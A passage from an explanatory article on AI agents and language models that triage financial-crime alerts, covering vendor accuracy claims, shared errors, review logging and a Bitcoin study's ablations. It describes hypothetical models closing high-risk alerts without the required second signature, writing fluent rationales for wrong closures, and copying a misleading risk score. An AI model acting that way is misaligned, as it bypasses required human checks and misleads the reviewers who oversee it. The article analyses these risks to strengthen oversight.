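Other firms are going further. American Banker's *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* describes AI agents that help decide whether money-laundering, fraud and sanctions alerts are false alarms, with an early focus on first-level review. PYMNTS's *Revolut’s AI Outperforms Human Reviewers at Detecting Financial Crime* quotes a Revolut executive saying its systems perform "statistically significantly better than human reviews of the transactions". Revolut's investigators now handle only higher-risk cases. An outsider can't judge the performance claim without seeing the data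 and knowing how correct decisions were defined.

In a trial of software from the vendor SymphonyAI, the agents' decisions on sanctions alerts matched investigators' more than 98% of the time, according to RegTech Analyst's *SymphonyAI agents cut sanctions workload by 90%*. As with two human analysts, this agreement may come mostly from alerts that both closed. The useful figure would be the share of alerts escalated by investigators that the agents also escalated.

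None of these deployments seems to have a published independent evaluation. Research has gaps too. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) notes that one money-laundering study called its model's output analyst-style logic without comparing it with any analyst's work.

### Shared errors and persuasive rationales

Suppose 80 alerts a month at the hypothetical bank involve an advertised sale, and one analyst wrongly accepts a web page as proof that the sale took place. That analyst will review only roughly two of the 80. A language model that makes the same mistake could get all 80 wrong. As with tight criteria, there would then be no colleague applying a different threshold to expose the problem.

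On the other hand, a shared error is easier to find and correct. A checker who reads 20 of the 80 files has a 44% chance of seeing at least one of the analyst's two decisions, but would see the model's error in all 20. The bank could then correct the instructions and rerun the closed alerts. This works only if someone reads closed alerts and the bank tests the correction for new mistakes before using it.

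A second signature from the same model wouldn't help much, because the model is likely to repeat its mistake, but one from a different model might. The three models in the sanctions test failed for different reasons, so escalating an alert whenever either of two models escalates it could catch more listed people, while also causing more needless escalations. The paper doesn't report how many listed people two models both missed.

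An analyst's note that reads "cash business, no concerns" prompts a human second reviewer to ask questions, but a model can write four tidy paragraphs for a wrong closure as easily as for a right one. In Qwen's 17 contradictory misses, a reviewer who read only the rationale would have found a correct analysis. People already tend to rely too much on a score, and a fluent explanation may make them feel less justified in disagreeing, though none of these studies measured that effect. Showing the reviewer the evidence before the rationale is a sensible precaution.

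### When one model overrides another

The earlier definition of an override concerned people, but software can also depart from a required treatment. Suppose the ranking model puts the dealer's alert in the high band, and the language model classifies the sale as a sufficient explanation and closes the alert without a second signature. This is an override, and it is silent if the rationale covers only the sale. If a language model handled all 700 of the month's high-band closures this way, it would create 700 silent overrides, compared with the analysts' 60.

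It can be hard to tell which part of a system made a decision. Chaughule and colleagues examined a system for Bitcoin transactions in which a language model gave a verdict and wrote the justification, another check could cancel the model's flags, and a fixed rule flagged any case linked to a high-risk wallet. They measured what each part contributed by switching the parts on and off in every combination. The fixed rule accounted for about 94% of the system's tendency to flag cases, but someone who read the justifications would have credited a different part. The language model added flags only on lawful transactions, and the other check cancelled most of those.

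The language model also copied the risk score it was given. When the researchers paired clear evidence with a misleading score, the small Llama model followed the score in 96% of runs, compared with 16% for a much larger version. When a model copies the score, its agreement doesn't provide a second opinion. Hiding the score at the last step didn't solve the problem, because the software that gathered the evidence had already received it, and the pattern of its searches still gave clues to the score. A bank that wants an independent first review has to hide the score from the evidence-gathering step as well.

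This study tested one system on data whose transaction details were mostly anonymous numbers, so the model had little information besides the score. A bank's files are more readable, but the bank still can't assume the model's review is independent of the score without testing it, for example by changing only the score on a copy of an alert.

For each alert, the log therefore needs everything it records for a human review, including a separate reason for any exception, plus:

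- the version of the language model
- the instructions and evidence the language model received, and whether they included the score
- its assessment of each escalation condition and its recommended disposition
- any rule or check that changed the recommendation
- whether a person or a program made the final decision

The log should also include failed runs. In the Bitcoin study, a setting silently cut long instructions short, so the language model gave no verdict in 70% of reviews, while the fixed rule kept flagging cases. The new American guidance on model risk doesn't cover generative AI, so a bank has to write these requirements into its own policy. It also has to enforce them in the case system itself, because a program can close alerts without using the screen, even when the close button is disabled.
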